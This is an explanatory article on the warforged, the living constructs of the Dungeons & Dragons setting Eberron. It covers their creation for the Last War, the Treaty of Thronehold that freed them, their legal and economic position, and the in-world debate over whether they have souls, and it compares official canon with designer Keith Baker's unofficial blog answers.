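# Eberron's warforged and the personhood of constructs built for war

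## What are the warforged, and why were they made?

The warforged are living, thinking constructs in Eberron, a fictional world for the tabletop game Dungeons & Dragons. A manufacturing dynasty called House Cannith built them from wood, metal and stone and sold them as soldiers during the century-long Last War. The peace treaty freed them. Games in Eberron normally begin two years later, so a player who picks a warforged gets a character whose body was designed for combat in a war that has ended.

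### Eberron and its books

In Dungeons & Dragons, one player, the Dungeon Master, describes a world and plays everyone in it except the heroes, whom the other players control. The core rules cover fighting and magic but leave the choice of world to each group. Some groups invent one, and others buy a campaign setting, which is a published fictional world with its own map, history and peoples.

In 2002 the game's publisher, Wizards of the Coast, held an open contest for a new setting and received more than 11,000 one-page entries. Staff cut them to 120, then eleven, then three, asking for a longer proposal at each later stage. Keith Baker, a game designer, won $100,000 for his entry, *Thrilling Tales of Swords and Sorcery*. Bill Slavicsek, who directed the project, named the setting Eberron. Baker wanted to combine pulp adventure and film noir in a fantasy world, and he based its mood on the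 unstable years between the two world wars. Eberron uses magic where an industrial society would use machines, to light streets, drive trains and keep airships aloft. D&D Beyond's *Welcome to Eberron*, a 2018 primer for newcomers, likens the Last War to the First World War.

The *Eberron Campaign Setting*, by Baker, Slavicsek and James Wyatt, appeared in June 2004 and introduced the warforged as one of four new peoples open to players. Later books updated the setting for new editions of the game's rules: the *Eberron Player's Guide* and *Eberron Campaign Guide* in 2009, *Eberron: Rising from the Last War* in November 2019, and a supplement, *Eberron: Forge of the Artificer*, on 9 December 2025. The supplement mostly updates characters for the current rules. Christian Hoffer, reviewing it in EN World's *Eberron* (2025), complained that it relies on the 2019 book for lore and that Eberron has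 hardly grown since 2004. Hipsters of the Coast's *A First Look at Eberron* (2025) made the same complaint about the 2019 book, though its reviewer found fresh material on the setting's politics.

The 2009 books kept the 2004 book's starting date, 998 YK in the setting's calendar, and games still normally begin there. So after more than two decades of publication, the warforged are still two years free, and the publisher has never had to decide how their freedom turns out.

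### Canon, and Baker's own version

Eberron's canon is what the official books state. In *Eberron Continued*, Baker values it as a common language. A player can join an unfamiliar group, ask to investigate the Mourning (the disaster that ended the war), and be understood at once, even though the designers deliberately left its cause unstated and each Dungeon Master decides it privately.

They also ruled at the start that novels, including Baker's own, would not count as canon. In his *Dreaming Dark* novels, a warforged called Pierce acquires an artefact named Shira. When Baker later wrote an official sourcebook, *Secrets of Xen'drik* (2006), he gave Shira game statistics but left Pierce out, because he wanted each group to decide what happens to her. He does not always follow the sourcebooks either. He did not work on *The Forge of War*, the official history of the Last War, and he ignores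 how it portrays one of the nations.

Baker, who invented Eberron, has answered players' questions on his blog for years. Newcomers can easily mistake these answers for official ones, but he labels them unofficial and warns that they may contradict the books. *Excerpt* (Baker, 2025), an article on House Cannith, includes a passage headed "Kanon vs Canon" that explains where he has changed the new supplement's list of the house's spells. A question about the warforged can therefore have an official answer, a different one from Baker, and a third in a particular group's game.

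### The Last War and the house that supplied it

For centuries a single kingdom, Galifar, held most of the continent of Khorvaire. When King Jarot died in 894 YK (Year of the Kingdom), the law of succession favoured the claimant in Cyre, the richest of the five provinces, but his other heirs would not accept her. The provinces became the Five Nations, each trying to rebuild Galifar under its own ruler. In *Manifest Zone*, Baker describes the next hundred years as long stretches of soldiers glaring at each other across static lines, broken by bursts of heavy fighting and shifting alliances.

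House Cannith was ready for this. It is one of the dragonmarked houses, families whose members can inherit a magical mark on the skin and who have built businesses around its power. Cannith's is the Mark of Making. Before he died, Jarot had pressed the houses for new weapons because he feared enemies whose identity differs between chronicles, and workshops that made civilian goods had switched to making arms. He also ordered human-sized mechanical soldiers, but they were too expensive and not intelligent enough to be useful.

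Cannith expeditions meanwhile searched for forgotten techniques in old ruins, including those of Xen'drik, a jungle continent that giants once ruled. A kind of warforged had existed there tens of thousands of years earlier, but it is unclear who first made them. *Secrets of Xen'drik* credits the quori, spirits from the region of dreams, who wanted bodies to inhabit. *Tales of the Last War*, a volume of fiction, credits the giants and says the quori stole the secret. The sourcebook should take precedence under the designers' rule about fiction, but its account comes from an ancient talking relic, which may be wrong.

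Around the middle of the war, Merrix d'Cannith accepted a commission to build a large army of golems, mindless figures animated by magic. Golems were appealing because they never tire, but they cannot judge a situation for themselves, and artificers (the setting's magical engineers) had to make each one individually at enormous expense. Merrix wanted soldiers that could direct their own actions and a way to mass-produce them. His solution for mass production was the creation forge, a magical installation that, in Baker's description, manufactures a construct's body and draws the spark of life into it.

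The first results, in 959 YK, were the warforged titans, which were huge, barely sentient, and able to solve only simple problems. Baker compares them to tanks. An ordinary soldier had no chance against one, and he estimates that it takes twelve or thirteen fireballs, a standard battle spell, to bring one down. Armies learned to lure titans into swamps or collapse bridges under them.

Merrix's son Aarren (Baker and others also spell it Aaren) made the breakthrough in 965 YK. Kanka's *Aaren d'Cannith*, a page on a site where players keep setting notes, describes him as a philosopher as well as an artificer. While his father worked on weapons, he studied the nature of life and sought to bring real consciousness to metal and stone. Using a modified creation forge and a wide mix of materials, he produced constructs that were fully alive. D&D Beyond's *Homebrew Warforged (2024) Species Details*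 repeats the stock description of the warforged, which calls this breakthrough "unexpected". The two accounts could both be right if the house wanted better soldiers and only Aarren was trying to create a mind, though that is an inference.

Father and son then fell out over what to do with it. Aarren believed the house had created life, and he refused to see living beings used as tools. Merrix ignored him. Aarren had no power to stop production, so he left. His whereabouts remain a mystery in the setting, and divination magic can establish only that he is still alive. The first objection to the trade in warforged came from their inventor, about thirty years before any government acted on it.

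Production went ahead, and later generations grew more capable. The youngest could master magic and advanced study. The nations bought them as equipment. According to World Anvil's *Warforged*, another player-made page, they had much the same standing as a soldier's armour or a siege engine. Few people minded a country owning a titan it had paid for, but they were less comfortable with it owning something that walked, talked and seemed to feel. Cyre, where Cannith had its seat, fielded more warforged than any other nation, and by the end of the war every nation had some.

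According to Baker, Cannith's ideal product was a weapon that made rival nations come back to buy the counter to it, not one that ended the war. The warforged were therefore made both because the nations needed soldiers that did not tire and because Cannith made more money the longer that need lasted.

The need ended in 994 YK with the Mourning, which destroyed Cyre and left a warped wasteland, the Mournland. Nobody in the setting knows whether it was a weapon, an accident or the accumulated effect of too much war magic, and fear of a second one brought the nations to terms. Cannith lost its leader, Starrin, along with its oldest enclaves and many of its factories. Baker thinks the divided house was for that reason unable to block the clause of the Treaty of Thronehold that shut the creation forges. The treaty, which also freed the warforged, dates from 996 YK. (Baker prints 998 in one post,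 evidently a slip, since the same sentence puts the peace within two years of the Mourning.)

### A living body

Game of Tomes' *Warforged*, a player-made page under the title of the 2019 book, describes warforged anatomy. Root-like cords carrying alchemical fluids serve as muscles. They wrap around a frame of steel, darkwood or stone, and armoured plates cover them. The face has a hinged jaw and crystal eyes under a heavy brow. The rest of the build depends on the warforged's intended job, and some models are no bigger than halflings, the game's smallest common people.

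Warforged do not eat, sleep or breathe. They have no sex, though some adopt a gender. A typical warforged is between two and thirty years old, and none has yet shown signs of ageing, so nobody knows how long they live.

The 2004 rules went further and made them immune to poison, disease, paralysis, exhaustion and much else. In *IFAQ*, a collection of his blog posts, Baker recalls that he enjoyed feeling like a juggernaut, but by 2014 he had decided that the immunities were excessive, because too many dangers that frightened the other characters didn't matter to a warforged. Later editions have brought the warforged closer to creatures of flesh by allowing them to be healed and, with difficulty, poisoned.

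Under the 2004 rules, a warforged kept the same armour for life. The 2019 book lets it take on new armour, which some players felt undermined the original idea. Baker answers that a warforged still doesn't wear armour as a person does. It spends an hour stripping off its outer plates and fusing the replacements to itself piece by piece, which he compares to a human peeling off their skin and gluing on new skin. He thinks most warforged never do it.

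Someone also asked Baker whether warforged can cry. In his own version of Eberron they cannot, because their crystal eyes don't need tears. A grieving warforged instead trembles along its root-like muscles, making its plates chime faintly against one another, and it may hug itself and tap its fingers on its forearms. Baker suspected the official answer would be that warforged can cry, because no rule says otherwise. The official books tend to allow such things, while he likes to ask what a being with this particular body would do instead.

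### "Magical robots"

Most people compare the warforged to robots. Bell of Lost Souls, a games news site, recommended them with the two words "magical robots", and D&D Beyond's primer introduced them as terrible machines animated by magic to destroy. In November 2019, Baker called the robot analogy flawed. He argued that warforged, though made of wood and metal, are living creatures that have muscles, a circulatory system and feelings, and can be healed or poisoned. He added that they have souls, but granted that people in the setting dispute this.

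Some players share his irritation. When D&D Beyond previewed the 2025 supplement, one commenter thought the new artwork looked like a generic science-fiction android, and another wanted more "soft squishy bits".

Baker is right that warforged anatomy isn't clockwork. But much of his list concerns what warforged are made of, and the comparison is also about how they came to exist. Someone designed them for a function, manufactured them and sold them, and that remains true even if their muscles are roots. His point about feelings matters more, because it separates a warforged from a machine that only acts as if it were hurt. Baker also makes good use of the idea that warforged are manufactured. He suggests that a warforged barbarian might experience rage as a battle mode, and that a warforged sorcerer might be a sort of living wand.

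In 2014 Baker described the warforged as "beings built to serve as weapons" who have to work out what they are for once the fighting has stopped. Unlike an ordinary veteran, a warforged has no life before the army that it can try to return to. It was made as a soldier, and has to find something else to do in a body that someone else designed for killing. The first character Baker played in an Eberron game was a warforged artificer called Smith, who had adamantine plating and was always developing new tools. Baker wanted to see what happened when the invented being became the inventor, but the group had no proper fighter, so Smith ended up doing most of the close combat.

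## What did the Treaty of Thronehold give the warforged?

In canon, the Treaty of Thronehold freed every existing warforged in 996 YK and banned the making of new ones. According to a passage on Kanka that appears to come from an official sourcebook, the signatory nations recognised the warforged as "a free people". The fullest account of the terms comes from Baker's blog, which is unofficial.

### The terms

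Baker's post "Treaties and Laws" lists the treaty's terms. The signatories, known as Thronehold nations, promise not to attack one another, accept a set of borders, and agree on reparations. They let the dragonmarked houses do business everywhere and give house members the same legal protection as citizens. Citizens of one Thronehold nation have the same rights as locals when they travel in another.

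In Baker's version, the treaty covers the warforged in its lesser arms-control provisions, alongside bans on particular magical weapons and war rituals. It forbids anyone to build more warforged, frees those who already exist, and makes each of them a citizen of the Thronehold nation whose citizens originally bought it.

Because citizenship depended on who had bought them, every warforged with a surviving buyer got a country, but most were left under the government that used to own them. Baker explains in another post that a newcomer to one of the Five Nations normally has to swear fealty to the nation and to a local noble, who can refuse. The newcomer promises to obey the noble, pay taxes and serve if conscripted. The treaty spared the warforged the audience with the noble, but nothing in Baker's account suggests that it also spared them these duties. If it didn't, a nation could free its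 warforged soldiers and draft them again in the next war.

The promise of equal rights is limited. Baker stresses that Thronehold was a treaty, not a constitution, so each nation keeps its own laws. The Five Nations inherited the Galifar Code of Justice from the old kingdom, but Karrnath and Thrane have made it harsher, and Darguun, a goblin state in the south, doesn't use it at all. The equal rights clause covers travellers, who get whatever protection the locals get, even if that is very little. Each nation largely decides how to treat its own citizens, as long as it respects the treaty's specific bans. It could not, for example, legalise the sale of warforged.

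### Disarmament and Bulwark

In a 2015 question-and-answer post, Baker called the benefit to the warforged incidental. Every nation ended the war with warforged troops, and disbanding them showed that it was standing down. In his opinion, the first draft of the treaty ordered the destruction of all warforged, and people who had worked with them during the war had to lobby hard to change destruction to freedom. Even among these sympathisers, he doubts that many thought of the warforged as a new race.

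Freeing the warforged was a weaker form of disarmament than destroying them, because a free soldier can enlist again. The ban on production partly makes up for this, since no nation can replace the warforged it loses. Kanka's *Politics of Thronehold*, an apparently unofficial essay on the setting's diplomacy, describes the two measures together as the treaty's most serious effort at disarmament. It also gives the other dragonmarked houses a commercial motive. They relied on Cannith to turn their inventions into goods they could sell everywhere, and they feared that it would soon be able to bully them, so they acted when the Mourning left it leaderless.

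Many warforged tell a different story, in which Bulwark, one of their own, won their freedom. Kanka's *Bulwark*, a player-made page that seems to reproduce an official entry, describes him as the personal servant of King Boranel of Breland and the liberator of the warforged. Nobody has seen him since the treaty. Many warforged honour him in a way that most people reserve for gods. According to some rumours, he lives under a new name; according to others, he is in the Mournland as the Lord of Blades. Divination can neither find him nor show that he is dead. The rulers of Khorvaire worry that if he returned, he might unite the warforged, who might then want their own state.

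In remarks on the same page, Baker notes that canon contains little about Bulwark and offers two possible histories. Bulwark might have been an ordinary soldier who often questioned incompetent officers and whose courage caught the king's attention, or Cannith might have built him as a royal bodyguard. Baker prefers the bodyguard. He imagines Bulwark playing a strategy game with Boranel and talking over the war all night, until watching the king fight for his people inspired Bulwark to fight for the warforged. In this version, Bulwark is more of a child to Boranel than any of the king's actual heirs.

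Baker has also suggested merging Bulwark with Three, a warforged in *Five Nations*, a sourcebook he did not work on. According to Kanka's *Three*, Three fought his way to Boranel's side at a bridge in 976 YK, when the king was cut off from his army, and has been with him ever since. In Baker's version, "Three" was a unit designation and "Bulwark" the name the soldier later chose for himself.

Bulwark's service to the king, his reputation and his disappearance therefore appear to be canon. The draft ordering the warforged's destruction, the lobbying and the all-night conversations come from Baker. The two accounts fit together reasonably well, because a warforged with influence over the king would have made an excellent lobbyist. But the official entry, as Kanka reproduces it, calls Bulwark the liberator without saying what he did to earn the title. A Dungeon Master could decide that he changed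 the treaty, or that governments struck the bargain and the warforged credited a missing hero.

### Closing the forges

Baker's 2015 answer was to a reader who asked why a treaty that treated the warforged as individuals would also shut down the forges, the only means of making more of them. To the reader, this seemed "like neutering an entire race".

Baker replied that this too was about the balance of power. Cannith could produce armies if its forges kept running. People already doubted that the Five Nations could enforce the Korth Edicts, the old agreement that limits the houses' political and military power, and nobody wanted Cannith to have its own army.

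This explains why the negotiators closed the forges, but the reader's complaint was that closing them wronged the warforged. Baker's remark that hardly anyone saw them as a new race doesn't answer that complaint either, because it only explains how the negotiators could have overlooked the problem.

There is a better defence, which Baker doesn't make. Neutering removes an ability the animal had, but the treaty took no such ability from any individual warforged. Warforged can't procreate, as Baker mentions in another post, and the forges belonged to Cannith, which used them to make soldiers for sale. The treaty stopped Cannith from manufacturing people to order, a practice close to the one Aarren had objected to thirty years before.

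Part of the complaint still holds, because the treaty left the warforged with no way to have successors. Even if they never age, each death now permanently reduces their number. The negotiators could have given the forges to the warforged, or allowed a small number of new warforged, free from the start. In *Politics of Thronehold*, warforged disagree about this. Some want a peaceful handover of the forges, while the Lord of Blades promises to restart the abandoned ones in Cyre by force. Others don't care, or doubt that their kind should continue, given how it began.

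Giving the warforged the creation forges might not be enough, either. Baker says the creation forge draws on the full potential of the Mark of Making, and only someone who carries that mark can operate even one of Cannith's standard arcane forges. If creation forges have the same limit, warforged who owned one would still need a member of House Cannith to run it. Fear of another Mourning might justify closing the forges in a hurry, but it is much less clear that it justifies keeping them closed forever without consulting the warforged, the people most affected.

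Cannith may not have obeyed the treaty. Baker writes only that the house "appears" to have shut its forges down. Kanka's *Merrix d'Cannith*, which also seems to repeat official text, describes the grandson and namesake of the Merrix who created the first warforged. He has hidden a working creation forge in the house's enclave in Sharn, a city in Breland, and is still making warforged there. He is also keen to expand into Xen'drik, where the treaty doesn't apply. Every artificer who trains in Breland hears rumours about the forge.

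The 2025 supplement keeps the ban in force. Posters in *The Story of Eberron*, a thread on the EN World forum, quote its rule for high-level characters who want to build a warforged titan. Building one takes 250 days, costs 200,000 gold pieces and breaks the treaty, and breaking the treaty "risks reigniting open war across Khorvaire". (The book mistakenly calls it the Treaty of Korth, as one poster noticed.) Another poster noticed that the book's illustrations form a story when put in order, starting with a Cannith artificer secretly making a warforged in Sharn.

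### Four cases

Baker's short summary of the treaty doesn't settle every warforged's position. The answers below are inferences from his wording, and there is no ruling on them from Baker or in the official books.

Suppose a warforged that Breland bought travels to Thrane. It is a Brelish citizen, so Thrane owes it the same protection as one of its own citizens, but it is unclear whether the comparison is with citizens in general or with Thrane's own warforged. The Church of the Silver Flame, which dominates the country, denies that warforged have souls, and local warforged often end up in indentured servitude. If the visitor is entitled only to what they get, the clause protects it very little. The plain sense of "the same rights as a citizen" favours the visitor, and Thrane can hardly claim that a soldier Breland paid for owes it money, so a Brelish warforged may well be safer in Thrane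 than a local one.

The warforged that Cyre bought are worse off. The treaty freed them too, but the rule makes warforged citizens of the *Thronehold* nation that bought them, and Cyre, which no longer exists, is not one. Read literally, the rule leaves them stateless. Human refugees from Cyre have a similar problem, but they have a prince, Oargev, who is campaigning to have Cyre recognised again. A stateless warforged could swear fealty to a noble elsewhere, but Baker thinks most nobles turn away anyone who doesn't intend to live on their land, and a noble who dislikes warforged could refuse. Without citizenship, a warforged could lack even the law's protection against murder. In a post on the people of the Shadow Marches, most of whom are not Brelish citizens, Baker imagines a Brelander realising that he could murder a Marcher without legal consequences. Baker adds that people don't act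 on this, partly because they assume that any Marcher they meet belongs to a house whose members have citizens' rights.

Darguun signed the treaty and still practises slavery. Its ruler, Haruuc, would like to end the custom because he needs the goodwill of nations that consider it an atrocity, but the treaty doesn't oblige him to. A human visitor has only the protection that Darguun gives its own people, whereas the treaty specifically frees warforged and rules out selling them. This could make a warforged harder to enslave legally in Darguun than a human or a goblin, depending on what the grant of freedom means. If it only released the warforged from their owners in 996 YK, Darguun could enslave one later by whatever process it uses for everyone else.

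A warforged that Merrix made last year has the weakest claim. "All warforged" might mean only those alive when the treaty took effect, which would make the new one an illegal weapon. Even if the phrase covers all who will ever exist, the new one has no lawful purchaser, and so no country. It could ask a noble to accept it as a subject, but revealing its true age would be evidence of a crime. Its best protection is probably the one Baker describes for Marchers, which is that strangers will assume it is an ordinary veteran with ordinary rights as long as they don't ask where it served.

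### Free on paper

Thrane and Karrnath found a way to keep their warforged working. The official-looking text on Bulwark mentions the two countries' "indentured labor force" and says both would welcome proof of his death because his return would threaten it. According to *Politics of Thronehold*, the state charges each warforged for the cost of building it and the supplies it used as a soldier, and the warforged works off this war debt, mostly in civil construction. Armies do not normally charge soldiers for their rations, and charging warforged for their construction is like charging other soldiers for being born, since the warforged never agreed to the purchase.

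This may still be legal, because indenture is not sale, and the clause about travellers doesn't help warforged who are citizens of the country indenturing them. Their remaining option is to persuade their own rulers. One sample character in *Politics of Thronehold*, a warforged called Anchor, wants to appeal directly to the head of Thrane's church, an eleven-year-old girl, but officials keep sending Anchor from one office to another. Even if Anchor gets a hearing, a powerful cardinal limits what the girl can do.

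In Breland's cities, workers and employers argue over whether wages should reflect biological differences, which presumably means whether someone who needs no food or sleep should be paid less. Kanka's *Hectran* reproduces a fictional news report about a warforged barrister of that name who has petitioned the crown over land grants for veterans. Hectran lists more than four hundred warforged whose applications have stalled, few of whom have even had an acknowledgement, and blames the prejudice of petty officials. A retired general who backed the grants replies that nobody is getting any land, because local lords want it for themselves. Both explanations could be right. Brelish warforged are still much better off, since they can practise law and petition the king, and Parliament has a committee on warforged relations.

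Baker thinks prejudice against the warforged is more common than prejudice against elves, dwarves or halflings, who have been part of society for centuries and were not built as weapons. He expects most warforged to gather in cities, partly because they own no property and find it easier to start out among their own kind. Outside the cities, he imagines one working on the farm of a soldier it served with, or staying on as a tavern's bouncer. He also likes the idea of a grateful noble giving a group of warforged enough land for a village in return for their service. Some villages would welcome a warforged blacksmith looking for work, while others would drive him out.

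The warforged started with nothing, but that does not mean the law bars them from owning property later. The Handy Haversack's *Building Eberron Adventures*, a copy of the 2019 book's material on Sharn, includes a tavern called the Red Hammer that two warforged run for other warforged; anyone else needs a warforged friend to vouch for them. In the richest part of the city, a boy clears the way for a warforged covered in jewels and wearing a fur cloak. A few streets down, a noble berates a warforged servant for losing an invitation.

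The bleakest example is in the same book's introductory adventure, also on The Handy Haversack. A criminal gang kidnaps the son of a member of a dragonmarked house and forces the father to recruit searchers for the ruins under Sharn. He hires out-of-work warforged, "people no one would miss", pays for their silence and signs them to binding contracts. By the time they find what the gang wanted, several weeks later, a few of them have died. Nobody in this story owns a warforged, but the recruiter can still find workers who are short of money and have no one to ask after them.

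If a government breaks the treaty outright, little happens automatically. Baker points out that there is no "Army of Thronehold". The signatories have set up an international tribunal, but he calls it an experiment that they are still figuring out. Their real sanction is to expel the offender, after which any nation may attack it and its citizens lose their legal protection abroad. This is far out of proportion to a dispute over indentured labour, because it risks the war the treaty exists to prevent. It would also hurt the warforged it was meant to help. The warforged of Thrane are Thrane citizens, so if the other nations expelled Thrane for mistreating them, those who escaped across the border would have no rights there.

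## Do the warforged have souls, and does it matter?

Warforged clearly think and feel, and the Treaty of Thronehold made them free people in law, but canon doesn't settle whether they have souls. Many people in Khorvaire assume that a thing without a soul can't really be a person. The negotiators at Thronehold had to treat personhood and souls as separate questions, because they had to decide what to do with the warforged while they still disagreed about souls.

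### Feeling without tears

In *Dragonmarks 5/9*, Baker answers a reader whose Dungeon Master had ruled out warforged emotions. He says any Dungeon Master may do this in their own game, but an official article says warforged are capable of emotional behaviour. According to Baker, House Cannith would happily have removed this and many other traits, but most of its artificers could only repeat Aarren's process without understanding it. The house instead trained new warforged to concentrate on their purpose and suppress distractions. After the war, some began to explore their feelings, while others kept suppressing them.

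House Cannith tried to train emotion out of the warforged, which is good evidence that their feelings are real. A manufacturer might fake emotion to please its customers, but Cannith's customers wanted soldiers. The training also explains why a warforged can seem emotionally inexperienced. Baker says they have little context for what they feel, and Mark Silcox and Jonathan Cox's 2012 essay "Do Warforged Dream of Magically-Sentient Sheep?" calls their emotions "somewhat naive". Silcox and Cox value the warforged as a way for players to try out philosophical experiments.

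Baker gave his warforged a chime of grief partly because their bodies can't shed tears, and partly because he dislikes nonhuman peoples who are just humans with pointed ears or green skin. His warforged can't smile either. The trembling that causes the chime is involuntary, like a tear. Tapping both forearms is closer to letting oneself sob, and tapping only one is like a sigh. If a warforged's plates aren't metal, the sound is more like rain.

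Tears are only the human body's way of showing grief, and a being can grieve without them. Anyone who searches a warforged's face for grief will find nothing, and may conclude that it feels nothing. But a soldier who had spent years beside a warforged would probably know the sound of its grief. This may be partly why, in Baker's version of the treaty talks, the warforged's defenders were people who had worked with them.

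### The Question of Souls

*Races of Eberron* (2005), an official sourcebook that Baker co-wrote, describes the dispute at Thronehold in a passage quoted in *Do warforged have souls*, a 2019 discussion on a question-and-answer site for role-players. House Cannith and Thrane argued that the warforged had no souls and so were not living creatures. No known method could turn one into an undead creature, even a ghost, and nobody knew of a warforged soul in Dolurrh, the realm of the dead. Breland answered that warforged must have souls because magic could raise them from death. Cannith and Thrane replied that no warforged had come back with any story of an afterlife.

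The negotiators never settled what became known as the Question of Souls. According to the book, they freed the warforged because the warforged showed independent thought and free will. On his blog, Baker treats their freedom as a by-product of disarmament. Both accounts can be true if disarmament explains why the talks covered the warforged and free will explains why the nations didn't scrap them. Cannith was not a neutral witness, because if the warforged were alive, the house had spent three decades selling living beings.

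Breland had the best single piece of evidence in *raise dead*, a standard spell that revives people only if the soul is "both willing and at liberty to rejoin the body". If the spell works the same way on everyone, a revived warforged has a soul. Cannith could reply that the spell merely repairs a warforged, and one commenter in the discussion similarly suggests that the rules might exempt warforged from the need for a soul. But the people of Khorvaire could test this, because a soul can refuse to return and a broken machine can't. If the spell failed on a warforged that had asked to stay dead, that would support Breland's case more than another successful revival.

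The missing memories need explaining, since the argument assumes that other people sometimes remember something, but having no soul is only one possible explanation. A warforged's soul might go somewhere other than Dolurrh, or might keep no memories outside the body. Either would also explain why nobody has met a warforged soul in Dolurrh, so Thrane's two observations together provide little more evidence than one would alone.

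Thrane's own religion also weakens its case. In *Dolurrh, the Realm of the Dead*, Baker describes Dolurrh as a place where souls gradually lose their memories and finally their shape. In a 2018 exchange reproduced in Sage Advice's *When you die your soul goes to Dolurrh*, he says several faiths, including Thrane's Church of the Silver Flame, believe souls pass through Dolurrh to somewhere else and leave only remnants behind. A church that believes this can't treat absence from Dolurrh as proof that a soul never existed, though it can fairly ask why no warforged has left even a remnant.

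The argument from undeath is odder, because the facts behind it have changed with each new edition of the rules.

### What the rulebooks call them

Every creature in Dungeons & Dragons has a type, which helps determine what magic can affect it. The 2004 book made the warforged "living constructs", halfway between a golem and a human. The 2019 book made them humanoids, like elves and dwarves. D&D Beyond's *How Eberron*, an official preview of *Forge of the Artificer*, announced that they would become constructs. Dungeon Mister's *Warforged D&D 2024 (5.5e)*, a players' guide to the published version, confirms the change.

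| | 2004 | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Living construct | Humanoid | Construct |
| Healing spells | Reduced effect | Full effect | Full effect |
| Poison | Immune | Resistant | Resistant |
| Disease | Immune | Immune | No immunity |
| Undeath | Impossible | Possible | Not by magic that needs a humanoid |

In 2004, spells for repairing objects worked better on a warforged than spells for healing people. After the 2019 change, healing spells worked as well on a warforged as on its companions. The 2025 change could have undone this, because under the 2014 core rules the basic healing spell, *cure wounds*, didn't help constructs. The 2024 core rules had dropped that restriction. The new type is mostly an advantage for the warforged. EN World's *Wizards of the Coast Reveals Revised Eberron Species Details* points out that spells limited to humanoids no longer affect them. Dungeon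 Mister explains that *hold person* can't paralyse a warforged now, though *hold monster* can.

Baker says warforged could not become vampires under the older rules because they were constructs, but could under the fifth-edition rules, which made them humanoids. He wouldn't use a warforged vampire himself, since a warforged has no blood to drink or to lose, but he likes the idea of an undead warforged that drains life directly. Being humanoid also meant that a necromancer could raise a warforged as a zombie, which their 2025 creature type presumably prevents. Thrane's evidence was therefore true under the 2004 rules, false under the 2019 rules and partly true again under the 2025 rules, even though the setting's starting year remained 998 YK.

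None of this can decide whether warforged are persons. One contributor to the 2019 discussion argued that warforged must have souls because the rules class them as humanoids and promise them the same benefits from healing magic. If their souls depended on that type, they would have lost them in December 2025, when a supplement reclassified them as constructs. *Raise dead* refers to any dead "creature", so Breland's argument doesn't need the humanoid label anyway. The same supplement reclassified the kalashtar, people bound to spirits from the region of dreams, as aberrations, the same type as mind flayers, and they are still playable people with minds of their own. "Construct" now covers both a mindless golem and a warforged barrister like Hectran. Players can learn from the type which spells will work on a character, but very little about who that character is.

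### Where a soul might come from

On his blog, at least, Baker has consistently treated the source of warforged souls as a mystery, but not their existence. He said flatly in November 2019 that the warforged have souls, and an older post, *Dragonmarks 5/9*, already says that they possess souls of unknown origin. When a reader asked for his favourite mysteries without a canonical answer, Baker, in *Gloom Digital on Kickstarter!*, put first the question of where warforged souls come from, which assumes that they exist. *Races of Eberron*, by contrast, tells Dungeon Masters to expect controversy over whether warforged have souls.

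Baker also separates what players know from what their characters know. In a comment on his blog, he writes that "WE know" warforged have souls, while many people in Eberron find the idea ridiculous. His reason seems to be Breland's, since he says elsewhere in the comments that warforged can be resurrected "and thus presumably have souls". A poster in *Do warforged have a soul*, a thread on the D&D Beyond forum, reaches the same conclusion without qualification. The argument from resurrection is stronger for players, who can read the spell's exact terms, than for a priest in Thrane, who has to infer them from what happens.

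The simplest theory of where warforged souls come from is that Cannith makes them along with the bodies. But the "spark of life" in Baker's description of the creation forge could equally come from somewhere else.

One of Baker's readers proposed that warforged have the reincarnated souls of the dead, and that the ghulra, the unique mark on each warforged's forehead, is a catalogue number. Baker called this a big "if" but explored the idea. If House Cannith knew, he suggested, it would have kept the records in its central enclave at Eston, now lost in the Mournland. It might also have secretly sold its clients weapons that captured their victims' souls for its vaults. In that case, the house would have sold armies warforged with the souls of people those armies had killed. In a less sinister version, the forges would gather worn remnants of souls in Dolurrh, which would at least explain why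 warforged start life without anyone else's memories.

A third theory is that quori spirits might inhabit the modern warforged. William the Gonnagle, a player on the forum of the games publisher Paizo, reads *Secrets of Xen'drik* as implying that the quori wanted the bodies of Xen'drik's ancient warforged as a way to survive the coming end of their own age. He thinks the same might be true of modern warforged, but stresses that each Dungeon Master decides. Another poster supposed that a quori loses its awareness on entering the body, which would explain why warforged don't behave like quori.

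In his strangest suggestion, Baker imagines warforged souls as fragments of an overlord, one of the primordial evil powers that the Silver Flame keeps imprisoned. The fragments are small enough to slip through the overlord's bonds. When a warforged dies, its soul is drawn into the body that some warforged are building for the Becoming God, and the overlord will return once enough have died. But each soul is innocent and unique as long as it isn't reabsorbed, so a warforged hero does good just by staying alive.

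The quori and overlord theories fit the missing memories best, because the soul would have somewhere other than Dolurrh to go. Baker's overlord story also shows that a soul's source need have little effect on what a warforged is like, since even a soul made from something as evil as an overlord can belong to someone blameless.

### The sword and the paladin

The Church of the Silver Flame exists to protect the innocent from supernatural evil, and it teaches that noble souls strengthen the Flame after death. According to Baker, the Church doesn't accept that Cannith could manufacture a soul, so it doesn't count the warforged among the innocents it must protect. Even though the treaty freed them, the faithful still see them as tools for battle, like swords.

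The warforged could have souls even if the Church is right that nobody can manufacture one. Human parents produce a child's body without knowing how to make a soul, and nobody in Thrane concludes that children are soulless. Under several of the theories above, Cannith may likewise have built only the body. Lacking a soul also wouldn't by itself make a warforged a tool. It could not join the Flame when it died, but it could still be hurt and could still object to being used.

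A reader told Baker about a warforged paladin, a holy warrior, in a game where most of the Church's hierarchy didn't regard him as a living being. Baker replied that in his own campaign nobody can decide to become a paladin, because a paladin has to be called, and that Cannith could not build one. He therefore considers the warforged paladin proof, "to those with eyes to see", that warforged have souls.

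The Silver Flame's call to a warforged paladin shows that he has a soul only if the Flame calls only beings with souls. A priest who thinks of warforged as weapons can deny that premise, since a sword can be holy without having a soul. The better reply is that a paladin has to answer the call, which a sword can't do. But that mainly shows that the paladin has a will of his own, which the negotiators at Thronehold had already accepted without agreeing about souls.

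Holy magic alone would be even weaker evidence of a soul. Followers of the Blood of Vol believe that the blood of the living contains a divine spark. Malevanor, one of the faith's high priests, is a mummy with no blood and, by the faith's teaching, no spark, yet he casts spells. Baker suggests that he draws on the divinity of the people around him, and that a warforged priest could do the same. A sceptic in Thrane could explain a warforged paladin's powers similarly.

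The paladin does make the Church's position harder to defend. If Cannith could not have built his calling, what it did build doesn't fully explain him, and comparing him to a sword is much less convincing. Baker thinks such a paladin could change Thrane or provoke a backlash. The reader wondered what would happen if the head of the Church made him a cardinal, and Baker thought that would work very well in a game.

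Proof of a soul would matter a good deal to a Silver Flame believer in Thrane, where people often call the warforged "the soulless". It might help the warforged working off their war debt in Karrnath less, since the faith doesn't dominate there. Baker says that many Karrns still see warforged as property, and that during the war ordinary people everywhere probably accepted owning them by not thinking of them as alive. He compares this to *Star Wars*, where an audience minds much less when the robot C-3PO loses an arm than it would if Chewbacca did.

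## How do beings built for war live without one, and why do some follow the Lord of Blades?
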